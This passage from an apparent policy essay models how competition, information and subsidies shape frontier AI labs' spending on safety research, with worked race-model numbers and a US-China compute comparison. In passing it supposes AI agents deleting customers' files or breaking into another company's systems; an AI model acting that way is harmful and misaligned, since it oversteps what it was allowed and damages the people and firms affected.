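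| Control | Unclear | A named safety lead, with a written right to appeal refusals to the board |
| Shortfall | No rule | The lab makes up the missing share the next quarter |
| Unused compute | No rule | Outside safety researchers can use it |
| Evidence | None promised | A published total, checked by an outside auditor |
| False reporting | No stated penalty | Legal liability |

If a lab's compute is growing fourfold a year, it grows by about 41 percent a quarter. A lab that falls 10,000 chips short this quarter should therefore add about 14,000 next quarter. Adding only 10,000 would let it gain by delaying, the same weakness that made the 2023 pledge so easy to postpone.

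The chips also have to be usable. Under a 10 percent minimum, the invented lab would have to give safety researchers 50,000 chips. If these were spare chips scattered across many data centers and available for only a few hours at a time, the lab would meet the total, but the researchers couldn't use them to study the largest models. The pledge should specify how much of the compute must come in a single large block, and whether capability teams can take it back when they are busy.

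Dean and Larsen suggest that labs could start by reporting their compute in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, then move the reports to financial disclosures or another document with stronger penalties for false statements. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if false ones could get the company into trouble.

Finally, the lab should state in advance when it may change the percentage. It might need to do so if an important line of alignment research fails, or if a fire at a data center leaves it short of chips. A useful rule would allow changes only after the lab publishes an explanation and waits, say, six months, except in an emergency. Managers could then correct a bad number, but they couldn't quietly drop the minimum to finish a model before a competitor.

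## How competition changes the share a lab chooses

A lab's managers could know exactly how well safety research works and still spend less on it than the public would want. One reason is that a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the lab. Another is that chips used for safety don't help build the next model, so a cautious lab may lose its lead to a rival.

Lowering the risk of extinction can be worth far more to the public than to a lab's investors. By the earlier valuation of life, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion to Americans. If investors value the invented lab at $500 billion, the same reduction is worth only $500,000 to them as investors.

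Managers who care about the public won't necessarily spend more on safety. If they think their rivals are careless, they may cut safety work to stay ahead because they see winning as a way to protect everyone.

### A contest between equal labs

Suppose *n* equal labs compete for one prize, and each uses a share *s* of its compute for safety and the rest for capability. A lab's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its capability spending, so a lab that outspends one rival by 10 percent wins about 55 percent of the time. If it wins, the prize survives with the same probability as in the single-lab formula:

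expected value = (1 − s)² / (sum of (1 − s)² over all labs) × exp(−H0 × (s/s0)^(−β))

The other labs get nothing. When a lab raises its capability spending by 1 percent, its own term rises by about 2 percent. That term is also 1/n of the sum, so its chance of winning rises by only 2(1 − 1/n) percent. In equilibrium, where no lab can gain by changing its share alone:

2(1 − 1/n) × s/(1 − s) = β × H

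This is the single-lab condition with the exponent *a* replaced by 2(1 − 1/n). With a 25 percent risk at a 5 percent share and β = 0.5, it gives:

| Labs | Exponent *a* | Safety share | Risk at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single-lab example | 0.5 | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Two | 1 | 9.5% | 18.9% |
| Five | 1.6 | 7.0% | 21.5% |
| Very many | Close to 2 | 6.1% | 22.9% |

These numbers are illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the chance of winning is proportional to the square of capability spending. If it were proportional to the spending itself, two labs would each choose 14.5 percent, and if it were proportional to the fourth power, they would each choose 6.1 percent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains why a small lead might matter. The first company to succeed can attract data, hardware and talent, and its customers may find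 it costly to switch.

Each lab would prefer that both spend more on safety. If both raised their share from 9.5 to 14.5 percent, their chances of winning would stay equal and each lab's expected value would rise by about 4 percent. If only one did, its chance of winning would fall to 47 percent and its expected value would fall by about 2 percent, while the other lab's expected value would rise by about 6 percent.

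So far, we have assumed that a lab's safety work protects only its own prize. If a catastrophe at any of n labs would ruin them all, and each lab contributes equally to the hazard, a lab gets only 1/n of the benefit of its own safety work. The exponent then becomes 2(n − 1), and the share a lab chooses falls to 6.1 percent with two labs and 2.5 percent with five.

### More labs, faster racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

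When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because it lowers every competitor's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

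That result depends on a lab having little influence over the total risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms, where the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the leader pauses, the danger stops growing, at least until its rival catches up. In the model, both firms race when the risk is low, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

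*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much each cause of racing matters, with every lab's safety share fixed at 5 percent. Three racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, which is full speed in Gan's other model, and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three instead chose the capability research share that is best for them as a group, 0.06 percent, the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 to 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent. That share is best for the labs alone, since the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else.

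If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each lab still counted only a third of the hazard its own research adds, the risk would fall to 12 percent. If each lab counted all of that hazard but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent. The two causes multiply each other, so their relative importance depends on which one Gan removes first. Competition for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the gap in risk if removed first and 39 percent if removed second. When the starting risk is 25 percent, these shares are 69 and 20 percent.

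Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that labs would choose to spend half of their compute on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for labs to spend that much, but it doesn't measure how strong competition actually is.

### When more information makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between AI teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins and then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team dislikes losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

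If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
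|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is harmful here because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. With full information and an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

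Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information in risky technology races*, object that the more capable team doesn't always win a real race, because research involves luck. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a lab too little to be worth the risk, and the race is safe whatever the labs know. When luck matters moderately, publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private. Publishing them is the most dangerous option only when a small lead nearly decides the race. Labs have often overtaken one another, which suggests small leads have not been decisive so far, but that could change if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

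Labs can also keep an agreement more easily when they can see what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, considers firms that can stop only once. If a firm learns very slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race forever. Detection prevents this once it is fast enough, but faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

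The effect of sharing information depends on what labs share. Publishing exact benchmark scores for unreleased models could intensify a close race. Letting an auditor confirm that each lab is within a compute limit reveals much less about who is ahead, and gives the labs a reason to stay within the limit.

### When cheaper compute or safety makes things worse

In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each lab buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of all labs' combined performance. In one example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them, but each 1 percent gain in performance makes the system about θ percent less safe.

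Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a lab's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If the odds start at 3 to 1, they improve to about 3.6 to 1 when θ is 0.5 and worsen to about 2.5 to 1 when θ is 1.5. Cheaper compute therefore makes the race safer when θ is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them, and nobody has measured θ for frontier AI.

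Making safety cheaper can also fail to reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a breakthrough that makes alignment much cheaper but leaves deployed systems just as risky, because companies use it to build more capable systems at the old level of risk, an effect called risk compensation. In rare cases the total risk could even rise, though Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice. If companies already build the most capable systems they can, they can't compensate in this way, so any safety improvement lowers the risk.

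In Gan's race model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same division of compute. But they respond by putting more compute into capability research, so the risk falls only to 66 percent and they lose about a quarter of the benefit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more optimistic, because faster safety progress makes its firms more willing to pace. On balance, better safety methods probably still help, but by less than a test on one fixed model would suggest.

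### What encourages labs to spend more on safety

Customers reward some kinds of safety. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that often crashed, however fast it was. Suppose, in the worked contest, that 1 percent more safety compute also improves a lab's products enough to raise its odds against its rival by 0.1 percent. The share that two labs choose then rises from 9.5 to about 12.4 percent.

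Neglecting safety can also slow a lab down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lab also loses skills when researchers leave over safety concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over such concerns in 2024 and has since given talks to its current employees, according to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*.

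These incentives mostly reward safety that someone can observe. A customer will notice if a coding agent deletes files, but can't tell whether the lab has learned to align a model three generations ahead. Commercial pressure may therefore increase spending on reliability and monitoring while doing little for long-term alignment research. Mills also reports pressure against spending on safety, since labs need steadily better models to justify their stock-market valuations.

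Liability can give a lab a reason to consider harms that its customers don't notice, because it may have to compensate the victims. If liability made each lab give three times as much weight to reducing the hazard, the two labs in the contest would each choose an alignment share of about 18 percent. But a lab worth $500 billion can't pay for trillions of dollars of damage, and nobody could sue after extinction. Liability works better for smaller accidents with similar causes, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems.

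### Why published safety research gets too little money

A rival's catastrophe could also harm a lab, which gives the lab one more reason to pay for safety research. If it publishes its safety methods instead of keeping them secret, they can make its rivals' models safer as well as its own. Most published safety research is a public good, meaning that one lab's use of it leaves just as much for others and it is hard to make anyone pay for it.

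Labs also underfund safety research when they can use each other's results. Suppose the five labs in the contest publish all their safety research. Each lab then cuts its own safety share from 7.0 to about 1.5 percent, because it can rely on the others. The combined research protects each lab as much as a 7.3 percent share of its own would, so the risk stays at about 21 percent. Each lab uses about a fifth as much of its resources on safety, but puts most of what it frees up into racing.

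If one decision-maker set every lab's share and valued the labs' other work as in the single-lab example, each lab would spend about 8.8 percent of its resources on alignment and the risk would fall to about 9 percent. In practice the difference would be smaller, since labs repeat some of each other's experiments and a method that works on one company's models may fail on another's.

*Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes two ways that outside safety work can fail to make a lab safer. The lab may do less safety work of its own, as in this example, or it may build more capable models because it feels safer. A government that funds outside alignment research should watch for both, for instance by requiring labs to maintain their own safety spending.

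In Gan's race model, publishing capability research can slow the race. In the ideal case, every lab publishes its findings at once, so none can get ahead and each slows to the pace that is best for the group. In practice, labs publish late and leave out much of what they know, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

### Comparing the remedies

A common minimum safety share addresses the fear of falling behind. If both labs in the contest must spend at least 14.5 percent on safety, neither falls behind the other by spending that much. But labs may respond by moving other compute into the race. In Gan's model, when every racing lab must use 25 percent of its compute for safety, the labs stop serving customers and raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the labs also coordinated their research shares. This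 result is extreme because the labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race, but it is still a reason to combine a safety minimum with a limit on capability research, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

Subsidies work best when they are tied to safety, and general compute subsidies are riskier. If a government matched every chip used for safety in the two-lab contest, each lab would cut its own share from 9.5 to 7.6 percent, but its safety compute including the match would rise to the equivalent of 15.2 percent. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough general subsidy to one lab makes the race very safe, because its rivals can't compete and it can be careful without losing. But a small subsidy can make the race more dangerous. Even helping the lab that fears a disaster more can do this, because its less cautious rival reduces safety to keep up.

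Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers and a cautious public AI project can also help in some circumstances. When few firms compete, extra resources may make the race safer, so a government could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. But this would concentrate power in a few companies, and critics already warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

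Coordinated pacing is the most direct way to reduce the pressure to race, but it requires nearly every leading lab to take part. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too. In Gan's model, if only one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

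The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not set a common pace or limit the speed of development. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, with no penalties. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race. Regular meetings between the companies to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, so a stronger agreement would probably need government backing.

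Liability requires the least coordination, since courts can apply it to one lab at a time. It also addresses harm to outsiders, which a voluntary agreement among labs could ignore. But labs would still race for the prize, and liability can't cover the worst outcomes. A common rule with audits seems better suited to those outcomes, liability to smaller accidents, and public money to published research.

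### How much of its lead the United States can spend

A rule that binds only American labs may help their Chinese competitors. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed fanciful. If a few months' lead could bring lasting military superiority, even a short slowdown might look too risky.

Parrack replies that the main American advantage is its compute, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American lab about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which matches the square-root assumption.

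The American lab could therefore cut its research compute to about 29 percent before its research became slower than its rival's, if the ratio of 3.5 also applies to research compute. The invented lab would then keep about 134,000 of its 470,000 capability chips. Dean and Larsen's cap would leave it with 150,000, enough to stay slightly faster. The AI Futures Project's example would leave it with 50,000, so its research would run at about 61 percent of its rival's speed. At that rate, a four-month lead would disappear in about ten months, not counting any advantage from better AI researchers or any capability gains from safety work.

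Compute also matters after a model is built. Parrack calculates that if China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI workers. This advantage would remain even if the two countries' models were equally capable.

The case has weak points, several of which Parrack raises. China might combine its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. If all of China's research compute went to one project, the total compute of an American lab with a third of America's compute would be six times what that project uses, not 18 times. Export controls on chips might also fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and find out too late. A larger compute advantage wouldn't help much if one decisive discovery mattered more than the number of AI workers.

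Racing doesn't reliably protect the lead either. China could take much of it by stealing model weights or copying American methods, and Parrack argues that a slower pace would give labs time to improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if one country races, the other is more likely to race too. It disputes the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials might also accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

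A moderate slowdown is probably safe for the United States while its compute advantage lasts. A cut as deep as the AI Futures Project's example would be much safer if China slowed too, or if the US government could loosen the limits once it saw the lead shrinking. Loosening the limits this way requires good intelligence about Chinese progress and deciding in advance how small a lead is acceptable.
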